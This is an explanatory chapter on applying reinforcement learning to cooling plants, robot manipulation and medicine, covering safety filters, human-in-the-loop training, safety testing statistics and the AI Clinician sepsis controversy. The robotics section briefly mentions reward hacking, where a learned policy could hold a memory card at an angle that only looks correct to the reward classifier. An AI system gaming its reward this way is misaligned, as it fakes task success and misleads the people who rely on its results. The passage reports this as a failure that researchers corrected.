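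Suppose the air entering the servers must never exceed 27 °C, and the policy has switched off a chiller. The filter can switch it back on. If the filter waits until the air reaches 27 °C, it will be too late, because the chiller needs ten minutes to have any effect. In the worst case, the air warms by 0.3 °C a minute, which adds 3 °C during those ten minutes. The filter checks only every five minutes, which can add another 1.5 °C, and the thermometer may read 0.5 °C too low. The filter therefore has to act as soon as the reading reaches

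$$27 - 3 - 1.5 - 0.5 = 22\ °\text{C}$$

The guarantee depends on every number in this calculation. If the owner later installs more servers and the air can warm by 0.5 °C a minute, the temperature can reach 30 °C even though the filter works as designed. Before the agent starts exploring, the designers must give the filter the limits, the largest possible sensor error, the worst way the plant can respond, and a safe action that remains available from every state the filter allows. Finding the worst case by trial and error would mean causing the violation that the filter is supposed to prevent.

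Without this knowledge, Luo and colleagues' filter relied on predictions from networks that were still learning, so it would respect the sensor limits only if those predictions were correct. Using the spread between ten networks' predictions adds a safety margin, but all ten learned from the same data and could make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the system stayed within the limits on actions, but they say they could not guarantee this for the sensor limits.

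Choosing how many chillers to run can require a filter to predict hours ahead. A chiller at the Trane sites could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so before switching one off, the controller had to predict whether the others could meet demand for that long. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the engineers wrote rules for this decision instead, based on their knowledge of the equipment and on past data.

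## Robots: practising on real hardware

A robot arm changes the scene each time it practises a task. Somebody has to unfold a shirt, pull a plug out of its socket or pick up a dropped screw before the arm can try again. A cooling plant runs continuously without a reset, and a video game resets instantly, but a robot on a workbench may spend a large part of the day waiting for one.

Experience is also slow to collect. The deep Q-network practised for 50 million steps on each Atari game. An arm that makes ten decisions a second would have to move continuously for 58 days to match that, not counting resets. The hardware wears out in the meantime, and Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe (2025) warn in *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* that naive exploration can lead to collisions, falls and irreversible damage. Practising in a simulator avoids these problems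 but brings back the simulation-to-reality gap, which is wide for cables, cloth and cardboard.

Robots that learn on real hardware therefore have to manage with far fewer attempts. They mostly do so with human help before and during practice.

### One training loop, step by step

HIL-SERL is a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that learns one task at a time from camera images. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on jobs such as pressing a memory card into a computer's motherboard, threading a timing belt over two pulleys and knocking a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. For most tasks, training went like this:

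1. A person steers the robot by remote control for about five minutes to collect some 200 examples of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one. A classifier learns to tell them apart from the camera images. It then supplies the reward, which is 1 when the task looks finished and 0 otherwise.
2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. These recordings go into a demonstration memory.
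3. The robot attempts the task with its current policy and stores each step in a separate practice memory.
4. If the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from, the person takes over with a 3D mouse, then hands back control. These corrections go into both memories.
5. The learning algorithm draws half of each batch from either memory, improves its estimate of Q and makes actions with a high Q more likely. The robot regularly receives the updated policy.
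6. A scripted movement or a person resets the scene, and the next attempt begins from a slightly different position.

Like Q-learning, the algorithm can learn from actions that somebody else chose, so it can use demonstrations, corrections and old attempts together.

Small choices in the set-up avoid a lot of work and damage. The memory card counts as inserted before its lock clicks shut, because a locked card is harder to remove. A conventional controller beneath the learned policy limits the commands it passes to the arm during contact, so that random movements do not crush the parts. The motherboard still worked well enough for the computer to start up after the robot had assembled it.

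The classifier was usually more than 95% accurate, so some reward hacking was still possible. For example, an arm could learn to hold the card at an angle that only looks right in the camera image. The researchers collected extra examples where necessary to correct such errors.

Luo and colleagues corrected the robot often at first and less as its policy improved, until it needed no help. They found that short, specific corrections worked best. If a person repeatedly takes over for a long stretch and finishes the task, the algorithm overestimates how promising the robot's position was, because the reward came partly from the person's skill.

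### What a few hours of practice achieved

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks and subtasks, with nobody intervening. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though the timing belt task took 6. The table compares some of these results with those of policies that only imitated people.

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
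|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Timing belt, two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

On most tasks, the imitating policies had the same number of attempts and a similar amount of human correction, so the comparison is fair. For the pan, where corrections are impractical, they had 200 demonstrations. The gain in speed comes from discounting. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a success after 4.8 seconds has a discounted value of $0.99^{48} \approx 0.62$, and one after 8.3 seconds only 0.43. Training a policy to copy a person doesn't reward it for being faster than that person.

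But human help was essential. The robot never succeeded on the three tasks that the team tried without demonstrations or corrections. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate was 100% on the pan, 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard. People did much of the exploring, at least on the harder tasks, and trial and error then made the robot's behaviour fast and reliable.

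The same kind of loop is still in use. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 demonstrations, adds corrections made with a 3D mouse, and compares its results with HIL-SERL's on five real tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) reports that researchers have also applied human-in-the-loop learning to vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

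### Espresso, laundry and cardboard boxes

π\*0.6 is a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Unlike HIL-SERL's policies, which start with one task and a few dozen demonstrations, it first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, then specialised it in longer jobs, such as making a double espresso with a commercial machine.

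After some demonstrations of the new task, the robots make several hundred attempts. An expert watches some of them and steps in to correct mistakes, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. The reward follows from that label:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a success} \\ -C & \text{at the end of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a large number. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the return from any moment. For an attempt that will succeed, this is minus the number of steps still to go. The advantage of an action then measures whether the next 50 steps, or one second, went better than expected:

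$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $V(o_t)$ is the value function's prediction from what the robot observes at step $t$. If the prediction is 600 more steps when the robot reaches for the cup and 520 a second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 520 + 600 = 30, which means the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot fumbles and the second prediction is 900 instead, the advantage is −350.

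The training software attaches the words "Advantage: positive" to actions whose advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" to the rest. Human corrections always count as positive. The policy learns to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, along with their labels. In use, it always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went well in training. This method, which the company calls Recap, lets the policy learn from failed attempts without copying them.

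The robots collect a batch of attempts with a fixed policy, and training happens afterwards. Each round of training restarts from the original pre-trained model and uses all the data collected so far, to help prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds.

Amin and colleagues report practice as a number of attempts, so the hours below are a rough estimate that assumes each attempt used all the time allowed in the tests. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it rises when the robot works faster or fails less often.

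| Task | Attempts in practice | Estimated robot-hours | Success after practice | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 33 | over 90% | up by half |
| Varied laundry | 737 | 102 | under 90% | more than doubled |
| Double espresso | 843 | 47 | over 90% | more than doubled |
| Cardboard boxes | 1,920 | 320 | about 90% | doubled |

These gains are measured against the same model after it was trained on demonstrations of the task, so they come from the practice. The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence for trial and error, because those robots received no corrections. Progress can be uneven. In box folding, throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

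The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours and assembled boxes that a factory used for its packaging. Ter and colleagues describe a scale of readiness from 0, for policies tested only in simulation, to 5, for commercial products. HIL-SERL's laboratory tasks would probably be at level 1 and the factory boxes at level 3, meaning real but controlled surroundings. People still labelled the attempts, stepped in and reset the scene. The policy explored little, relying on its own randomness and on human corrections to find new solutions.

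### Ninety-six robots and one policy

Practice goes faster with more robots, but if each one needs an expert to correct it, the number of experts has to grow too. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, Infinigence AI and the robot maker AgiBot looked for a way to drop the corrections once the robots had basic competence. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), they describe an experiment in which up to 96 two-armed robots practised the same task and shared one policy.

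The team tested five tasks and used the full fleet for one, packing a phone, manual, cable, charger and case into a box and closing it. This takes two to three minutes. Demonstrations and human corrections first brought the policy to 79.2% success. After that, operators only labelled attempts as successes or failures, reset the scenes and watched for danger.

The robots imitate successful attempts from the whole fleet, and the failures determine which parts they practise most. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It finds the ten most similar passages in the successful attempts and extends each by about a second on either side. The actions in those passages then appear more often in training. If one robot keeps dropping the charger, for example, the policy trains more on moments when other robots succeeded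 from a similar position.

Each short sequence of actions $i$ has a weight, which changes after every failure:

$$w_i \leftarrow \rho\, w_i + m_i$$

Here $m_i$ measures how much of the sequence lies inside the selected passages, and ρ, usually 0.88, gradually reduces the influence of old failures. If a sequence with a weight of 1 lies wholly inside one passage, its weight rises to 1.88, and a second such failure raises it to about 2.65. The chance of drawing a sequence for training is proportional to its weight.

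This is closely related to the basic policy gradient, although it looks like plain imitation. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the policy gradient multiplies everything in a failed attempt by zero, so it only makes the actions in successful attempts more probable. Yu and colleagues prove that the two methods update the policy in the same direction when the data come from the current policy. In practice, the memory also contains attempts by older versions of the policy, so the match is only approximate.

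### A working day with the fleet

The main run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour for lunch, and the fleet completed 9,834 attempts. Thirty faults affected 22 robots, and a new problem began somewhere in the fleet about every 22 minutes. The other robots kept working, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of total robot time to faults. If the system had waited for every robot to finish before each update, it would have collected about a third as many attempts, according to a calculation from the recorded times.

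The fleet lost more working time to resets than to faults. On average, 65 of the 96 robots were working at any moment outside the lunch break. Faults explain only about one of the 31 idle robots, and most of the rest were probably waiting for a person. The fleet finished 24 attempts a minute, so operators had to label an attempt and reset a scene every two and a half seconds.

The researchers tested the final policy on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 trials on each. The success rate for phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 25 failures in 120 trials to 2. The average across all five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. Six people operating the arms remotely achieved 75.0% on phone packing, though this is weak evidence of how well they would pack a phone with their own hands.

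In a smaller test with 16 robots, success rose from 79.2% to 86.7% with the failure-based selection, but fell to 64.2% when the policy imitated all successes equally. Robots that simply copy their own successes can therefore get worse. Training with eight robots also made the policy worse on two tasks. Each robot practised for the same time whatever the size of the fleet, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more attempts.

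Yu and colleagues also tried Recap, the method behind π\*0.6. It averaged about 86% over the five tasks and reached 75.0% on phone packing. This is weak evidence against Recap, because they ran their own version for a single round on an older model.

### A second controller near the limits

A person with a 3D mouse can rescue a slow-moving arm, but a walking robot may fall before anyone reacts. In *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), a second controller that relies on the equations of motion intervenes instead. The paper calls the learning controller the student and the second controller the teacher. A third component, the trigger, decides which of them controls the robot.

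The designers begin with limits on quantities such as the height of the robot's body. For one such quantity $x$, measured as a deviation from its target, the safe range and the smaller range in which the student may act are

$$|x| < c \qquad \text{and} \qquad |x| < \eta c, \quad 0 < \eta < 1$$

If the body has to stay within 10 cm of its target height and η is 0.6, the teacher takes over when the body is 6 cm off target. The remaining 4 cm allow for delays in the sensors, the computer and the motors. The teacher updates its equations with the latest measurements, calculates a response that brings the robot back inside the student's range, and returns control to the student.

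An action filter also prevents unsafe behaviour, but here the student learns from the interventions. The system stores the teacher's actions in a separate memory, and the student draws more of its training examples from that memory when the robot is close to a limit. These situations are rare in ordinary practice, so a student that drew its examples at random would train on few of them.

Mao and colleagues prove that the teacher keeps the robot within the limits as long as the error in its equations stays below a known bound. Ice or a sudden load could push the error above that bound, so they added a mechanism to estimate the error during operation and compensate for it.

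The hardware test of Real-DRL used a four-legged robot indoors. Policies trained in a simulator with random delays and friction broke the safety limits on the real robot, while Real-DRL stayed within them. After five minutes of practice (20 episodes of 15 seconds each), the researchers switched the teacher off, and the student could walk safely alone. With the teacher on, the robot also coped with kicks, a side push and a load of about 4 pounds dropped on its back. The evidence consists of plots and videos, which show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

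With each of four earlier methods, the robot fell or hit something on a simulated course with rough ground and ice. The teacher alone completed the course in 55.5 seconds. Real-DRL took 45.3 seconds and used 19% less energy, which suggests that learning improved on the teacher.

This arrangement suits walking better than making coffee. Engineers have good equations for a robot's body and can define a fall by a limit on height or tilt. Writing down the physics of a wet cloth, or a limit that prevents the robot from scalding a customer, would be much harder, so for such tasks a human supervisor is still easier to provide.

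### How many attempts show that a robot is safe?

The success rates above measure reliability, which is how often the robot completes its task, but not safety, which is how rarely it causes serious harm. A robot with a 99.9% success rate is unsafe if its one failure in 1,000 boxes crushes someone's hand, while a less reliable robot that only leaves some boxes open is harmless.

Success rates can be estimated from a hundred trials, but rare accidents need many more. As with the server rooms, the chance of seeing no serious failure in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance of one on each attempt. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, this chance must be at most 5%:

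$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Rate to rule out | Attempts without a serious failure | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 5,000 hours |

HIL-SERL's 100 successes in 100 attempts therefore rule out a failure rate above about 3%, but not a lower one. The 13 hours of espresso making come to roughly 230 drinks at 200 seconds each. Even if none of them involved a serious failure, the true rate of serious failures could still be 1.3%. A test that allows for one serious failure needs more attempts, about 47,000, to support the same claim of a rate below 1 in 10,000.

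A large fleet makes such tests feasible: at 24 attempts a minute, the 96 robots could complete 30,000 in about 21 hours. But engineers have to freeze the policy during the test and restart the count after every update, because an update that fixes one mistake can introduce another. The fleet's 9,834 training attempts are spread over many versions of the policy, so they can't be counted as a test of any one version. If engineers update a policy every hour and a robot makes 60 attempts an hour, each version gets at most 60 attempts, which can rule out only a rate above about 5%.

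A robot's practice attempts also have to resemble its future work. Packing thirty thousand boxes at a fenced-off table doesn't show how it will behave in a kitchen where a child might reach for the cup it is handling.

A separate safety mechanism can reduce the need for repeated testing. The limits in HIL-SERL's arm controller and Real-DRL's physics-based teacher do not depend on what the learned policy does, so engineers can test or analyse them once and keep them through many policy updates. They would have to repeat that work if a new policy took the robot into conditions the mechanism was not built for, such as faster movements or heavier loads.

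## Medicine: learning treatment rules when patients cannot be experimented on freely

No hospital would let a program try random drug doses on its patients, so researchers have mostly taken two other approaches. One is to learn from records of treatments that doctors have already given, much as some of the cooling projects learned from equipment logs. The best-known system of this kind recommends drug doses for sepsis. The other is to let an algorithm experiment on people, but only with actions that can do little harm. In Oralytics, a dental health trial, an algorithm learned when to send people prompts about brushing their teeth.

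### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels. Both treatments can cause harm at the wrong dose, and doctors disagree widely about how much of each to give.

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented a program that learned doses from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and described it as a Markov decision process:

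- The state was one of 750 groups of similar patients, which a clustering algorithm formed from 48 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory results.
- The action combined one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses, which gives 25 choices. The lowest level of each was no treatment.
- The reward was +100 if the patient was still alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between.

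The researchers counted how often each action had led from one state to another, leaving out any transition that occurred fewer than five times. From these counts they calculated the policy with the highest expected return, using a discount factor of 0.99. The AI Clinician could therefore only compare treatments that doctors had chosen in similar cases, and did no exploring of its own.

They then tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. The estimated return was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than the doctors gave and recommended vasopressors more often, 30% of the time instead of 17%. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate.

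If a share $m$ of patients dies, the average return is about $100(1-2m)$, ignoring discounting. A return of 84.5 then means a death rate of about 8%, and discounting would make it lower still. The real death rate in the test hospitals was 16.4%. Halving it by adjusting two existing treatments would be extraordinary, especially since, as Komorowski and colleagues point out, attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed. An improvement this large is a reason to look closely at how they obtained the estimate.

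### Twenty decisions and a million records

No patient in the test had received treatment from the AI Clinician, so its return had to come from off-policy evaluation. The researchers used a weighted version of importance sampling, which in its simplest form is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

where $G_i$ is the return of patient $i$ and $\rho_i$ is the product of the probability ratios for all of that patient's decisions. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate between −100 and +100. But if only one record has any weight, the estimate is simply what happened to that one patient.

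Suppose a patient's stay contains 20 decisions, and on each one the doctor has a 50% chance of choosing what the new policy would choose. The chance that they agree throughout is

$$0.5^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one in a million. If the new policy always picks a single action, every other record has a weight of zero. The next table gives the result for other rates of agreement, assuming that the decisions are independent and every stay has 20 of them.

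| Agreement on each decision | Records that match throughout | Expected matches in 79,073 records |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.08 |
| 70% | about 1 in 1,250 | 63 |
| 90% | about 1 in 8 | 9,600 |
| 95% | about 1 in 3 | 28,300 |

An agreement rate of 50% is probably not too pessimistic, since the doctors' fluid doses were close to the AI Clinician's only about 36% of the time.

To avoid discarding nearly all the records, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the 24 others 1% of the time. Every record then has some weight, but often very little. If the other actions share that 1% equally, each is about 2,400 times less likely than the recommended one, so a single step where the clinician chose a different action can reduce a record's weight by about that factor.

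Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues measured the problem on sepsis records from the same Boston database in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). Several people, including Komorowski, worked on both projects. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had a weight above zero under a learned policy that picked a single action in each situation. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay offers fewer chances for the policy and the doctors to disagree. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

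### What doctors see and databases leave out

An estimate based on few matching records is noisy, and a larger database would help. Hidden confounding is a worse problem because more records of the same kind do not reduce it. A confounder is something that influences both the treatment and the outcome, such as how ill the patient is, and it is hidden if nobody recorded it.

Imagine 100 patients with identical records. Half of them look very ill to the doctor at the bedside, and half look fairly well. A drug lowers the death rate from 40% to 30% in patients who look ill, and from 10% to 5% in the others. Doctors give it to 40 of the 50 who look ill and to 10 of the 50 who look well. The expected death rates are then

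$$\frac{40 \times 0.30 + 10 \times 0.05}{50} = 25\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10 \times 0.40 + 40 \times 0.10}{50} = 16\%$$

with the drug and without it. An algorithm that has only the records would conclude that the drug kills people, although it helps both groups. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can show that a database contains every confounder. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether anything important is missing.

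They also found learned policies that recommended very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated the untried alternative more highly. The AI Clinician's rule against rare transitions protects against this mistake. The AI Clinician also left out patients whose doctors had stopped treatment because they expected death, since those decisions were no longer meant to help the patient survive.

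The lower death rate among patients who received the recommended doses is especially weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues made the same kind of graph for their own learned policy, plotting deaths against the gap between the actual and recommended dose. It had the expected U shape, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero, but they got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. The sickest patients tend to receive the largest doses and die most often, so almost any policy that recommends modest doses will show more deaths where the gap is large.

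### How much the recommendations depend on the model

Gottesman and colleagues tested whether the same patient data would always lead to the same treatment advice. They sorted patients into 100 groups with a standard clustering algorithm and learned a policy, then repeated the process on the same data from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. These figures don't apply directly to the AI Clinician, which used 750 groups.

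Komorowski and colleagues tested a related weakness in their 2018 paper on the AI Clinician. Importance sampling uses the probability that a doctor would choose each action, which depends on how the patients are grouped. They kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different groupings. In 66.4% of these, the cautious estimate for the AI Clinician (the lower end of its 95% range) was above the optimistic estimate for the doctors. This favours the AI Clinician, but its advantage is less reliable than it appears from the headline figures.

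The choice of evaluation method also affects how good a policy looks. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat both the learned policy and the doctors. This happened because the only records that match it come from patients who needed neither treatment, and most of them survive.

### The critics and the reply

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) suspected that the AI Clinician also had the no-treatment problem, and that its high score came from the same bias toward healthy patients. They also objected to giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, and described a patient with very low blood pressure for whom their own version of the model suggested questionable doses.

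Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the method favours healthy patients when it evaluates a no-treatment policy, but argued that this could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician gives vasopressors more often than doctors do. If the bias were strong, they reasoned, it would have learned to do nothing. This is a reasonable answer to that criticism, but it doesn't rule out subtler differences between patients whose treatment matched the policy and those whose treatment didn't.

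They had several other answers:

- Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both treatments, so their results could not show whether the original ones were reproducible. One unusual patient proved little either.
- In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This shows that most recommendations were not bizarre, although an action that only one doctor in twenty chooses will rarely match for a whole stay.
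- Simulated patients who received the doctors' usual treatment had a death rate of 22.47% in the model, almost exactly the real 22.5%. That is a good check on how the model represents existing practice, but it can't show what would happen under a new policy.
- Rewarding survival instead of blood pressure was deliberate, because treatments that improve a patient's short-term readings can make long-term survival worse.

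Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that their graph of doses and deaths was flawed because it averaged the gaps between the doses each patient received and the doses the learned policy recommended. A patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less therefore counted as a perfect match. They added a version that summed the sizes of the gaps so that they could not cancel out.

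The two sides were closer on safety than the tone of their exchange suggests. Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and said it needed testing on current patients first. Some of them had helped write Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues' *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), which conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice, not for discovering new treatments. This seems the right lesson from the matching problem, since there are enough matching records to evaluate a policy only if it mostly agrees with doctors.

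### From records to the bedside

Tests on current patients have progressed slowly. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, an entry in a trial registry, describes an earlier study that ran the program in "shadow mode", with off-duty doctors reviewing its suggestions for batches of patient data. XP2 was to put the program on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, with 64 doctors and patients in total, to test whether it could run there in preparation for a large randomised trial. Imperial College London last updated the entry in February 2023, and it lists no results. Eight years after the original paper, there appears to be no randomised evidence that the AI Clinician saves lives.

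A bedside trial would also depend on how doctors use the advice. A program that only repeats normal practice is of little use, but when its advice differs, a doctor must judge whether it is better or dangerous. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 study in which doctors received safe and unsafe advice in a physical simulation, calls this the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

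In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with a different program, which estimates the risk of death under 12 treatment plans by looking up similar patients. They first evaluated it on 6,928 recorded patients, using weighted importance sampling. Its recommendations scored better than the doctors' decisions overall, but not for patients with abnormal signs in several organs, where a doctor might most want help. For those patients, its score was if anything lower than the doctors'.

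They then gave 228 American critical-care doctors up to six difficult written cases each. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Without advice, doctors chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the program, they did so 56.3% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. Doctors often changed poor advice into a similar but better plan. The experiment measured agreement with experts, not survival, but it suggests that a policy's own score poorly predicts what will happen when doctors use it.

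Newer systems still rely on records. VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, uses offline learning to recommend ventilator settings. Patients whose care resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in a test on 283 patients in Seoul, and 3.1 more in a test on 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that nobody had assigned these patients to treatment guided by VentPilot. The patients whose care matched may have been easier to treat.

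### Learning when to send a prompt

Oralytics avoids hidden confounding by letting the algorithm choose its actions at random, which is possible because those actions are so mild. Participants receive a sensor-equipped electric toothbrush and an app. Twice a day, an hour before the participant usually brushes, the algorithm either sends a prompt or doesn't. The prompt might offer feedback on recent brushing, dental information, or the chance to win a gift for the participant or a favourite charity.

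The algorithm therefore has two actions, compared with the AI Clinician's 25. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), its state is also small, consisting of the time of day, recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and recent app use. With so few quantities to learn about, the algorithm has some chance of learning from a small trial.

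In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed a reward that balances the quality of brushing against the burden on the user. A reward that counted only the next brushing session would favor sending a prompt whenever it was expected to add even a second of brushing. Users would probably start ignoring the prompts or delete the app.

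*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes an earlier study that recorded how 32 people brushed their teeth over 28 days without sending them any messages. The designers could use these records to study brushing habits, but not their main question of how people respond to messages, so the algorithm had to learn that during the trial.

### Pooling what participants teach

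Each person took part for 70 days, which gives 140 decisions. An algorithm that learned about each person separately would send nearly random prompts for much of that time. Oralytics instead pools data across participants. If morning prompts have little effect on the first ten people, the eleventh will receive fewer of them from the start.

Gazi and colleagues describe pooling as a tradeoff between two kinds of error. It makes early decisions less erratic because they use more data, but it pulls everyone's treatment toward what suits the average person. Someone who brushes well only after an evening reminder may get too few of these reminders. As a compromise, partial pooling starts from the group average and moves toward each person's own pattern as their data accumulate.

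*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes the trial as recruiting around five people every two weeks. Each participated for ten weeks, so about 25 would be active at once. This schedule suited pooling because people who joined later would benefit from what the algorithm had learned from earlier participants. The earliest participants bore more of the burden of exploration, although for them this meant only some badly timed messages.

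### Limits on certainty

A common way to explore in such trials is posterior sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Suppose the data suggest that an evening prompt adds 5 seconds of brushing, with a standard error of 10 seconds. The chance that the prompt helps is about 69%, so the algorithm sends it with probability 0.69. If more data reduce the standard error to 2 seconds, that chance rises above 99%, and the algorithm almost always sends the prompt.

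Trial designers usually stop the probability from going that far. If they set limits of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the algorithm will withhold one prompt in five even when its estimates strongly favor sending them. Participants brush slightly less as a result, but the algorithm can detect whether they grow tired of the messages, which it could not do if it always sent them.

The limits also help researchers who analyse the data afterwards. The computer records the exact probability of every action, whereas researchers can only estimate what an intensive-care doctor was likely to do. Within each state, chance decides who gets a prompt, so hidden differences between people cannot systematically favour one action. With a lower limit of 0.2, the weight for a single decision cannot exceed $1/0.2 = 5$.

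Whole sequences of 140 decisions would still be almost impossible to match. But brushing happens soon after each prompt, so researchers can study the effect of prompts one decision at a time. In the sepsis records, by contrast, the only reward comes at the end of the stay and reflects all the decisions together.

### Monitoring and results

An algorithm that contacts people twice a day needs supervision, because a software fault can go unnoticed for weeks. Oralytics got its brushing and app data from systems that an outside company developed and maintained. If a day's readings failed to arrive, the algorithm could treat the missing data as missed brushing. The Oralytics team therefore planned an automatic monitoring system before the main trial.

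When monitoring finds a fault, the app needs a fallback rule for making decisions, such as sending prompts with a fixed probability of one half until the data return. The messages would be less well timed, but researchers could still use the results because the choice would remain random with a known probability. Intensive care has no such harmless default, since withholding a vasopressor is also a treatment decision.

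The main Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and included about 11,000 decisions, 140 for each of 79 participants. The AI Clinician was trained on roughly 240,000 decisions from one hospital, but the much smaller Oralytics dataset is better evidence about cause and effect because every choice was partly random.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes the algorithm that made these decisions. The trial showed that online learning can run with real participants for most of a year. But everyone in it received Oralytics, so we can't tell from its results whether people brush better with the system than without it. Researchers would need a comparison group without Oralytics to find that out, and a group whose prompts followed a fixed schedule to find out whether learning adds anything to ordinary reminders.

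### Why drug doses are different

A badly timed message about brushing is a small annoyance, and the next decision comes within a day, but a badly chosen vasopressor dose can kill the patient. If the AI Clinician explored its 25 actions at random, it would sometimes withhold all treatment from a patient in shock.

The slow reward makes exploration less useful as well as more dangerous. Among the patients the AI Clinician learned from, 18.9% died within 90 days. If a new dosing rule lowered that rate to 17.9%, a trial would, by a standard calculation, need about 24,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agent that tried many different rules would need far more patients.

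Doctors do run randomised experiments with drug doses, but within much narrower limits. They compare a few treatments that experts consider similarly promising, such as two blood-pressure targets, and write down the rules in advance. Adaptive trials add a little reinforcement learning to this design. They gradually assign more patients to the treatment that has worked better so far, instead of assigning half to each throughout. Each patient usually receives a single decision, so the algorithm never has to learn a sequence of doses by trial and error.

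Even mild prompts carry risks. Gazi and colleagues warn that poorly timed prompts can make people stop using a health app, which ends both the help they receive and the algorithm's supply of data. Someone designing a similar system for people with depression or an eating disorder would also have to consider whether an ill-judged message could harm them.

### Deployment, analysis and redesign

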